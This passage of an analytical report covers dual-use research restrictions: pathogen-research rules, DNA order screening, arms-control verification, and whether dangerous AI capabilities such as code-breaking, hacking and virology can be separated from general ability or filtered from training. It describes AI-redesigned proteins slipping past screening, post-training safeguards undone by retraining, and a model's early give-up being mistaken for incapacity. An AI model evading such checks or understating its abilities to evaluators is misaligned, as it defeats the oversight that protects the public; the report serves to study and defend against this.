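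The board is an improvement on agencies that review their own grants, which is the main argument for the policy from NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya. But it is hard to predict which side of the line an experiment will fall on. Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 policy, said that the possible readings of the new one ranged from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gronvall thought the government meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The two usually disagree about the right amount of control, so if both object to the wording, it is probably at fault.

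A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose current funding and be barred from new federal grants for up to five years, but one who drops a useful experiment to be safe faces no penalty. Universities are therefore likely to avoid more work than the policy forbids.

The policy leaves out much of the world's research. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow it, although the select agent rules still cover private laboratories in the United States. It also permits purely computational design of new agents unless a listed foreign country or institution takes part. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* found that few other G20 members had comparable written precautions for high-risk research.

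Agencies were due to publish detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The 2025 suspensions continue until both the guidance and the board are in place.

### Screening orders for DNA

Governments can also separate harmful from beneficial uses at the point where a genetic sequence is made into physical DNA. Biologists who need a piece of DNA often send its sequence to a company, which makes it. Screening software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and if it finds a match, the company's staff check who the customer is and what the DNA is for. A vaccine laboratory can still get its order after answering some questions, and most customers never notice the check.

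Companies began voluntarily screening DNA orders in the mid-2000s, a few years after scientists showed they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Voluntary screening left large gaps. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

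A White House policy of 5 November 2026 sets firmer rules for DNA screening, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Federal specialists will test the screening software, whereas suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 rules. Desktop machines that make DNA in a laboratory must block any job that approved software hasn't cleared. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

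Privately funded buyers can still go to a supplier that doesn't screen. Such a supplier saves money and may win customers from those that do. This helps explain why DNA manufacturers joined the heads of several AI companies in June 2026 in asking Congress for a screening law that covers everyone (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Bills that would create such a law are before both chambers.

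Screening also has a technical weakness, because it uses similarity to a known sequence as a proxy for danger, and AI can make that proxy less reliable. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). They used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins on a computer, producing more than 70,000 variants that had different sequences but might still work. They then ran the variants through four screening programs.

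The programs had detected the original proteins reliably, but their results on the variants were uneven, and one flagged only 23 percent of them. After the developers repaired the software, detection averaged 72 percent. It reached about 97 percent for the variants that computer models rated most likely to keep their harmful function, so most of the variants that still went undetected would probably not have worked. Those ratings are only predictions, since the team didn't make the proteins to test them.

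The researchers had told suppliers and the government about the weakness and waited for it to be fixed before publishing. They also placed the sensitive data with an international biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see it. The advisory board had no such arrangement in 2012. This approach can work for data that few people need, but surveillance laboratories around the world would be a much larger group to vet. Some developers of biological AI intervene earlier, by leaving virus data out of training.

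### The case for a short list

Smallpox is the best evidence that a narrow restriction can work. Vaccination eradicated the disease, and its last victim died in 1978 after an outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England. Governments then destroyed their stocks or handed them over, leaving two approved stores, one in the United States and one in Russia. The World Health Organization inspects both and must approve any research on the live virus. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since the 1978 outbreak. Supporters of short lists can also point out that the 2012 rule applied to only a handful of projects out of hundreds and did not restrict tuberculosis research.

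Smallpox is a special case because eradication left no patients to diagnose or treat. That removed nearly all the legitimate demand for the virus, so two laboratories are enough. Flu, by contrast, kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and laboratories in most countries have to handle it. Even the smallpox restrictions depended on governments that hid things. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme included smallpox, and vials of the virus found in an American storeroom in 2014 had sat there for decades without anyone's approval.

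A short list also works best against people who have no access to the agents. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at an American army laboratory, who would have had access to anthrax whatever the list included. A list of existing microbes protects less as they become easier to build. In 2017, Canadian researchers who wanted a better vaccine revealed that they had used DNA ordered from a company to make horsepox, an unlisted relative of smallpox that had apparently vanished from nature. Smallpox's genetic sequence has been public since the 1990s, so containing the virus now depends on DNA suppliers as well as on security at the two laboratories that store it.

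## Do restrictions last longer where uses are easier to tell apart?

Inspectors at the two approved smallpox stores learn about little except smallpox. Inspectors at a drug company could learn valuable trade secrets, which is why American firms opposed such visits under the biological weapons treaty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) includes such differences in a theory of when governments can agree to limit weapons whose technology also has civilian uses. The theory explains a good deal about which agreements governments reach, but much less about how long they last.

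### Detection and disclosure

Governments that agree to limit a weapon need enough information to catch cheating, but each wants to protect its other secrets. How much information they need depends on distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military version looks different, whether it is made or deployed differently, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, so a rival can recognise one from a distance. Many military drones look just like civilian ones, so a rival would need a much closer look (the detection problem).

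Inspectors may learn things they weren't sent to find, which is called the disclosure problem. How much they learn this way depends on integration, or how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. An inspector looking for armed drones in a civilian factory might also discover the design of the factory's best commercial models, or where the country would build other military drones in a war.

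Vaynman and Volpe tested these ideas on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed over time, so there are 29 cases.

| Technology | Expected obstacle | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | Little | 2: long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | Limits on both |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | Disclosure | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Limits on most, with few or no inspections |
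| Hard to tell apart, few uses | Detection | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Limits on 3 |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | Both | 5: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology after 1970 | Limits on 1, without inspections |

The one exception in the bottom row is the Biological Weapons Convention.

For warships and similar weapons, governments handled the disclosure problem by keeping inspectors out or by limiting where or for how long they could inspect. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections, because intelligence services could tell what a shipyard was building. The Korean armistice let inspectors count weapons only at named ports of entry. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.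 They accepted very intrusive inspections, but only for a set period.

A country that has lost a war has less choice about accepting inspections. After 1918, Germany had to accept repeated surprise visits from Allied inspectors looking for arms production. It had 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and civilian goods. The inspectors tried to distinguish general machinery from machinery for weapons, but one firm made artillery under cover of railway work.

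### Why nuclear technology counts as hard to tell apart

Vaynman and Volpe class nuclear technology as one whose uses are hard to tell apart, even though reactor fuel can be distinguished from weapon material. They are rating the plants that make the material, which can supply a reactor or a bomb, rather than the material itself. A 1957 CIA report noted that a country with large reactors and processing plants needed "relatively little investment" to start a weapons programme.

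They argue that governments could still agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because nuclear technology has few uses. It produces electricity, explosives and radioactive isotopes, mostly at isolated sites, so an inspector learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only nuclear ones. The officials also thought inspections would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

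Other scholars attribute the treaty to pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. This is compatible with the first explanation, because pressure helps explain why countries signed even if the narrow use of nuclear technology is part of why they could tolerate the inspections.

Iran shows a limit to this argument. Inspections of its nuclear sites reveal little about the rest of its armed forces, but Iran still keeps inspectors out of the sites that were bombed, citing the danger of attack. Inspecting a technology with few uses is a small risk only for a country that does not expect the inspected sites to be attacked.

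### Long-range rockets

The rockets that launched the first satellites were missiles carrying a different payload. Sputnik went up in 1957 on a modified R-7, a Soviet intercontinental missile, and early American astronauts reached orbit on modified Atlas missiles. By 1962 the United States had identified the main Soviet space facilities, but its intelligence agencies reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used "the same boosters and launching facilities".

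In 1964 the United States proposed at a disarmament conference in Geneva that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. The plan did not limit space rockets, so a country could have stockpiled them and later turned them into missiles. To prevent this, the Americans wanted each side to declare its rocket factories, explain what each space rocket was for, announce every launch and let observers examine the rocket beforehand. The Soviet Union refused inspections, and the proposal failed.

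The two kinds of rocket then became less alike. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so the superpowers moved them into hardened underground silos and later onto mobile launchers. Space rockets became larger, kept using liquid fuel and took days to prepare on open launch pads. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell them apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and in 1972 and 1979 the two governments agreed to limit missiles, using satellites to check compliance.

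Vaynman and Volpe argue that this divergence mattered independently of better satellites, since satellites had already found the launch sites in 1962. But they report in their online appendix that the differences between the rockets became easier to see as satellites improved, so the two causes are hard to separate.

The appendix also gives other reasons for the 1964 failure. The Soviet Union had fewer missiles and expected to catch up, so a freeze would have preserved its disadvantage. American officials privately doubted their plan because inspecting the part of a missile that carries the warhead "might disclose sensitive US information". According to the theory, disclosure should have been a minor worry for a technology with so few uses.

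The difference between missiles and space rockets may not last. China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers, and Iran has tested solid-fuel rockets for both satellites and missiles.

### Anti-satellite weapons

Satellites changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s, observers could usually tell a satellite's purpose from its orbit and radio signals. Spy satellites, for example, often flew over the poles so that the whole Earth turned beneath them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but required no inspections, because American officials were confident that they would notice a significant deployment. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much reason to cheat anyway, since ordinary missiles could deliver warheads more cheaply.

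In the 1970s both countries increasingly flew spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. Armed forces and businesses came to rely on satellites for navigation, communications and much else, so an inspection could reveal far more.

The superpowers discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons three times and failed each time:

- **1978–79.** The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle. The United States considered the shuttle civilian and refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless. American officials had the same worry about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites.
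- **1981–82.** The Soviet Union made new proposals, which the Reagan administration rejected because of the difficulty of verifying them. The administration told Congress in 1984 that satellites built for other missions could serve as weapons, and that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.
- **1987–89.** American officials stressed that a ban would need inspections on site, but they were unwilling to accept the security risks of allowing them.

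The best evidence for the theory is that the two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979, while the satellite talks were making little progress. They also accepted inspectors in the missile treaties of 1987 and 1991. Bad relations therefore cannot explain why they agreed about missiles but not satellites.

Military interests might explain the lack of a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union had been testing such weapons since the 1970s, and the United States tested one successfully in 1985. A government that wanted to keep them had a reason to emphasise how hard a ban would be to verify, so the 1984 report to Congress is not neutral evidence on that question.

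### How far the pattern holds

Governments agreed on limits in only 4 of the 11 cases where uses were hard to tell apart, but in most of the other 18. That fits the claim that it matters whether uses can be told apart, although victors imposed a few of the limits on defeated countries.

The evidence on integration is much weaker. Among the technologies whose uses were hard to tell apart, governments limited three of the six with few uses and one of the five with many. Four agreements can be distributed over 11 cases in 330 ways, and 115 of these, or about 35 percent, would support the theory at least as strongly. The design of the agreements is better evidence than these counts. For example, nuclear inspectors got extensive access, while the naval treaties had no inspectors.

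The counts also depend on broad ratings. Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology as high or low, and when its features conflict, they decide which matter most. They describe chemical and biological weapons in the same way, as tools of specialised military units, with related civilian technology in widespread use. Yet they class chemical technology as having few uses and modern biotechnology as having many. There may be good reasons for this, but if chemical technology were moved to the other group, there would be limits in two of five cases in one group and two of six in the other, which is almost no difference.

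Their dates raise a similar problem. A 1972 treaty banned space-based missile defences, but the appendix discusses it under the period before 1970. Counting it after 1970 would add an agreement to a period when the theory predicts failure.

The study leaves out components, production methods and anything that only supports or improves a weapon, which excludes encryption, electricity, semiconductors and computers. The appendix rates most of its examples of excluded technologies as widely used, with uses that are hard to tell apart. It argues that including them would make the theory look better supported than it is, because governments had little reason to limit them. That is a fair reason to exclude electricity. But governments did agree to restrict exports of encryption and advanced computers through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the appendix counts similar export groups for missiles and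 nuclear equipment as arms control.

The study examines whether governments could agree and on what terms, not how long the limits held. Some of the longest-lasting treaties cover technologies whose uses are hard to tell apart. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, and the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. The naval limits were easy to check, but they lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan withdrew, and the 1987 missile treaty collapsed in 2019. Easy verification evidently does not keep a government in an agreement it no longer wants. A treaty's age is a poor measure of success, though, since the Soviet Union cheated on the biological convention for years.

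### Physical assets and shared norms

Vermeer puts more weight on whether the people involved agree on the rules and whether there is something physical to control. The second factor fits uranium and encryption well, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because satellites are physical too and the superpowers still failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons.

Genetic engineering is his main example of shared norms. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might create microbes that cause cancer. Many leading researchers voluntarily paused their experiments, and laboratories in universities and industry observed the pause without a treaty or inspectors. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming the work.

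Norms failed in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes. He had broken Chinese rules, and some other researchers had known about the work and not stopped it. Vermeer points out that the scientists at Asilomar belonged to a small field and mostly discussed safety. Gene editing involved more money and more people, who also disagreed about ethics.

He sees a similar change in encryption. In 1979 the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, began working with universities on how to review sensitive research, and they reached a consensus. The consensus broke down as businesses came to need encryption and felt shut out of decisions.

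Four technologies are too few to separate the effect of norms from the effect of how burdensome each restriction was. The pause before Asilomar delayed some experiments for a while, whereas the encryption rules cost companies sales for years. People may simply find it easier to agree on less burdensome restrictions.

### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Governments would probably refuse, because the inspectors could also learn about many other weapons and products.

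One proposal is for governments to limit what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other countries can often observe the effects of an attack without inspecting the software behind it. Its proponents acknowledge that governments can respond only after the damage is done. That makes such rules a weak defence against any harm too large to accept even once.

The forecast rests more on the theory than on the 29 cases, because Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only enable or improve weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. The forecast also concerns agreements between rival states. A government that inspects its own AI companies has less to fear from disclosure, because it is not showing their systems to an enemy.

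*The GPT Dilemma* (2024), by Hickey, who works at OpenAI, looks for parts of an AI system that might still reveal a military purpose. It rates each part separately on how easily its military uses can be told apart from other uses.

| Part | Distinguishability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very low | Developers keep the details secret, and a finished model fits in small files |
| Training data | Low | General data reveals little, though data for fine-tuning can reveal more |
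| Computing power | Low to medium | Large data centres are visible, but their purpose often is not |
| Software built on a model | Medium | Much depends on who is using it |
| Military hardware | High | Others can observe its type, testing and deployment |

A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could also help medics sort casualties on a battlefield, and fine-tuning it for the new task costs little. Hickey would therefore rather limit the weapons that carry AI than the models, since weapons' uses can be easier to tell apart. The American Aegis missile defence system, for example, could stop short- and medium-range missiles but not long-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to rely on it because it posed little threat to Russia's missiles.

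Hickey also suggests a measure of how closely civilian and military progress are linked. If civilian models improve by *x* percent and military capability rises by *y* percent as a result, a *y*/*x* ratio near 1 means rivals will have trouble telling civilian and military progress apart. He judged the ratio low in 2024 because models were not reliable enough for many military tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so that judgement may no longer hold.

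Limits on weapons would not cover military planning, intelligence analysis, cyberattacks or weapons research, which need little or no special hardware. Hickey concedes that even when inspectors can see a weapon, it would be difficult to confirm which AI model it uses, because its owner can easily change the software. Drones are a further problem, since Vaynman and Volpe already place recent ones in the dead zone. The proposal would work best for large weapons such as missiles and warships, which governments limited long before they contained AI.

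## Do dangerous AI capabilities come with general capability?

Governments would have less need to tell military AI models from civilian ones if developers could build a capable model without the dangerous abilities. Whether developers can do this depends on the ability. A model without the recipe for a nerve agent would probably still be useful for nearly everything else. But code-breaking draws on the same mathematics as a lot of legitimate research, and in 2026 models that had become good at mathematics also turned out to be good at code-breaking.

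### Three kinds of dangerous capability

Some of the danger comes from hazardous facts, such as the steps for making a particular virus spread more easily. Few people need these facts for legitimate work, so a developer could try to leave them out of a model without making it much less useful to most users.

General skills are dangerous when someone uses them to cause harm. A programmer fixing a piece of software and a criminal exploiting it both have to find its flaws first, so a model that couldn't find flaws would be a poor programmer.

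A few capabilities are risky even if no user means harm. The main example is automating AI research. A model that can design and run the experiments behind its successor speeds up its developer's progress, but it also leaves less time to find problems in each new model. Vetting customers doesn't reduce this risk, because the user is the developer.

| Kind | Example | What a developer loses by removing it |
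|---|---|---|
| Hazardous facts | How to make a virus spread more easily | Help for a small number of specialists |
| General skills | Finding flaws in software | Much of the model's value for programming |
| Capacities risky in themselves | Automating AI research | The faster research itself |

Many threats combine these kinds. A person making a biological weapon would need both hazardous facts and laboratory skill, so withholding the facts could still stop someone who had only the skill.

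### How closely hazard scores follow general scores

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the link between general and hazardous abilities in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, covering subjects such as reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then combined each model's scores into one number:

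general capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Here each z is the model's score on one benchmark, adjusted so that all the benchmarks have the same average and spread. The weights w are the ones that separate the models most widely. The weighted sum accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the benchmark scores.

Next they ranked the models by general capability and by their results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. To compare two rankings of n models, they used Spearman's formula:

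ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the rankings are identical, ρ is 1, and if they are unrelated, it is around 0. For hazardous knowledge it was close to 0.9, so the more capable models nearly always knew more that was dangerous.

Those models are long out of date, and the choice of test partly produced the result, because many WMDP questions resemble those in an advanced science exam. The correlation also comes only from models trained in the usual way, so it can't show whether developers could have separated dangerous capabilities from general capability if they had tried.

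Later evidence is more mixed. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research group Epoch AI again found one dominant general factor, but also a second factor that separated models good at long computer tasks from those good at mathematics and vision. This unevenness persisted in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

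Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months. They measured each model's knowledge of hazardous chemistry and biology, its resistance to persistent attempts to extract harmful help, and how usable its harmful answers were. Hazardous knowledge rose within every family. Resistance improved in only some families, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance.

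The correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the measures capture different things. But with only 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant, so these figures can't establish how strongly the measures are related. The rise in knowledge is more informative, because it suggests that hazardous knowledge accumulates by default as developers improve their models, while resistance depends more on each developer's efforts.

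### Code-breaking as a by-product of mathematics

Cryptography is a good test of whether a dangerous skill can be separated from a useful one, because breaking a cipher's design is almost pure mathematics. Public-key encryption relies on problems that mathematicians believe are hard but have never proved hard. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) warned in September that AI might overturn those beliefs.

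By then there were already signs of it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview developed. One was on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that its designers intended to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years in a US government competition. The model found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who didn't specialise in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of finding a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction of

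2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶, or about 67 million times.

The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker could use such a symmetry if they could find it efficiently, but nobody knew whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Looking for symmetries is ordinary mathematical work, so it is hard to see how a developer could train a model to do it for number theorists but not for code-breakers.

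The other attack was on a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, weakened to 7 of its usual 10 rounds of scrambling. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but it would still require an impossible number of encrypted messages. Neither result threatened any system in use.

The next findings did concern systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical and said they posed no immediate threat to the public, but are withholding their methods. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have identified the affected standards or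 disclosed whether the weaknesses break them or only make them less secure.

The December findings are unrelated to the papers that Anthropic had published a few days earlier, also using unreleased models, though the two are easy to confuse. Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that those papers slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of the newer standards meant to resist quantum computers. The December weaknesses don't affect the newer standards.

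It is not publicly known whether either company trained its model to break ciphers. The best evidence that the skill came with mathematical ability is indirect. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies told the US National Security Agency about much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. Anthropic concluded in July that the abilities behind its models' mathematical research also applied to cryptography. OpenAI solved an 80-year-old geometry problem with a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

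People already disagree about whether a related skill, Claude Mythos Preview's ability to break into computer systems, came from general capability. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this, and that the skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that Anthropic made a serious effort to train it for hacking with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This is an outsider's guess, though outsiders can't check Anthropic's account either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Two companies reaching a similar level at about the same time is consistent with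 general progress, but both may have trained their models for hacking.

The answer has limited bearing on restriction, because removing a dangerous capability can block beneficial uses either way. If code-breaking ability comes with mathematical ability, removing it means making the model worse at mathematics. If it needs its own training, a developer could skip that training, but cryptographers would then lose a way to find flaws before attackers do. They learn to trust a cipher by trying to break it. In a US government competition, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop, before it could become a standard. Goldwasser (2026) defends such testing for this reason in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*.

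VandeHei reports that the US government nevertheless asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it. He could not establish whether all of them did. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that laboratories outside the US are also doing such research, and they have called for a faster move to the newer standards. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards limit what a model does for its users but do not remove the underlying ability. OpenAI had taken the same approach to hacking in September, when it reserved its Astra model's most powerful abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

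### Slower gains in the laboratory

A model's knowledge of biology can far exceed its practical effect. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, covers practical problems in virus experiments. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their specialities.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether such models help people in a real laboratory, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

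A multiple-choice question already contains the relevant observations, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice them and carry out the work by hand. That may explain much of the gap between the two studies. But the trial is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Only about nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have failed to detect a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, but it can't show whether later models do.

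Anthropic's judgements also depend on the task. The company has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known types of weapon and a higher one for help with novel ones. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the company's tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance.

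General benchmarks are little use for judging specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Such a model might be able to redesign a toxin but not answer a simple question in English. A developer can restrict it without affecting programmers or students, but biologists who use it for medicine may need the same functions that make it dangerous.

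General models are also gaining specialised abilities such as protein design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing proteins that attach to chosen targets. A general model that writes and runs code could also operate a specialised model for someone who doesn't know how.

### Why a weakness may not last

In mid-2025, according to Anthropic, language models could not break the most basic ciphers. A year later, one of them improved on the best attack on HAWK. Hacking skills rose almost as steeply. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginners' tasks, but that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to. A regulator who had relied on either weakness would have had to start again within two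 years.

A sudden rise like this can come from gradual improvement in the model. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a model has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, it completes 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, of its attempts. At 95 percent per step it completes 36 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 82 percent. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can often go back and correct a mistake, but the calculation shows how a steadily improving model can fail at a dangerous task for years and then quickly become able to do it.

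Testers who stop too early can also mistake a model's lack of effort for a lack of ability. In its first runs on AES, Claude gave up and reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher then told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need plenty of prompting. After a few more similar messages and several days' work, Claude found the new attack.

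AI's abilities in biology may lag for longer, because results there take longer to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. Developers can therefore let a model attempt such a problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that work. In biology, cells take days or weeks to grow, and each experiment costs money. But these obstacles only slow improvement, and drug companies will pay well for models that are better at laboratory work.

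The same obstacles slow down anyone trying to make a biological weapon, who still has to obtain DNA, grow cells and repeat experiments that fail. These obstacles remain even when the model is good at biology, although a better model could reduce the number of failures.

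## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of an AI model?

A language model learns facts from the text in its training data, so a developer can try to keep out hazardous ones that few people need, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. The simplest way is to filter them out of the data before training. The developer can also confine them to a few of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) during training, then delete those parameters. Once a model is trained, the developer can try to make it unlearn the facts. All three methods change the product instead of vetting its users, as denser fuel did for research reactors.

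Dangerous knowledge has been much harder to restore by retraining when it was filtered out of a model's training data than when the model was made to unlearn it afterward. But a model can still use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. Their filter first searched each document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two such terms and passed. A small language model could then classify the rest as hazardous or not. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

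The strictest version skipped the second check and dropped every document that the search had flagged. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the second check in the final stage and removed 5 percent of the documents there.

They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Ren and colleagues had compared with general ability. They first had to fix the test, because a model could get 46 percent of the questions right by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and scored well below the unfiltered model on the ordinary one. The filtered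 models showed no clear loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of hazardous biology text. The filtered models learned some of it, but after 10,000 steps they still scored well below the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of the best, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text. Training on harmless Wikipedia articles was enough to quickly undo circuit breaking, but it did not restore any hazardous knowledge to the filtered models.

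These are good results for small models, which had little specialised knowledge of biology to lose. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two processors, so the experiment shows that the models resist a cheap attempt but is only weak evidence that they would resist a well-funded one.

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. It removed text that a classifier had flagged as hazardous and trained a model from scratch on the rest. The model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fell from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on general tests. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the filter removed

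(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = one third

of the model's advantage over guessing. But the unfiltered model had barely beaten guessing, so the experiment can't show how well a filter would work on a model that knows the subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading companies have said that they filter training data for harmful content, but none has explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

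Training data for DNA models is easier to filter, because databases already label each genome by species. When the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners trained the DNA model Evo 2, they left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The model predicted the sequences of such viruses poorly. It could still work with viruses that infect bacteria, which doctors can use against some infections.

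This gap was easier to close than the one in the text models. James Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on a modest collection of harmful human viruses, and its predictions improved even for viruses outside that collection. It also gained a weak ability to recognise mutations that help the Covid virus escape immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Predicting a sequence is much easier than designing a working virus. Still, the model had probably learned enough about genomes in general that it needed few examples to extend that knowledge to human viruses.

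### Confining knowledge during training

Any filter will misjudge some documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues note in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that the *Deep Ignorance* filter caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If that second rate held across the training data, more than half of the 8.4 percent that the strict version removed was harmless. The few hazardous documents a filter misses may also matter more in larger models, which learn more from each example.

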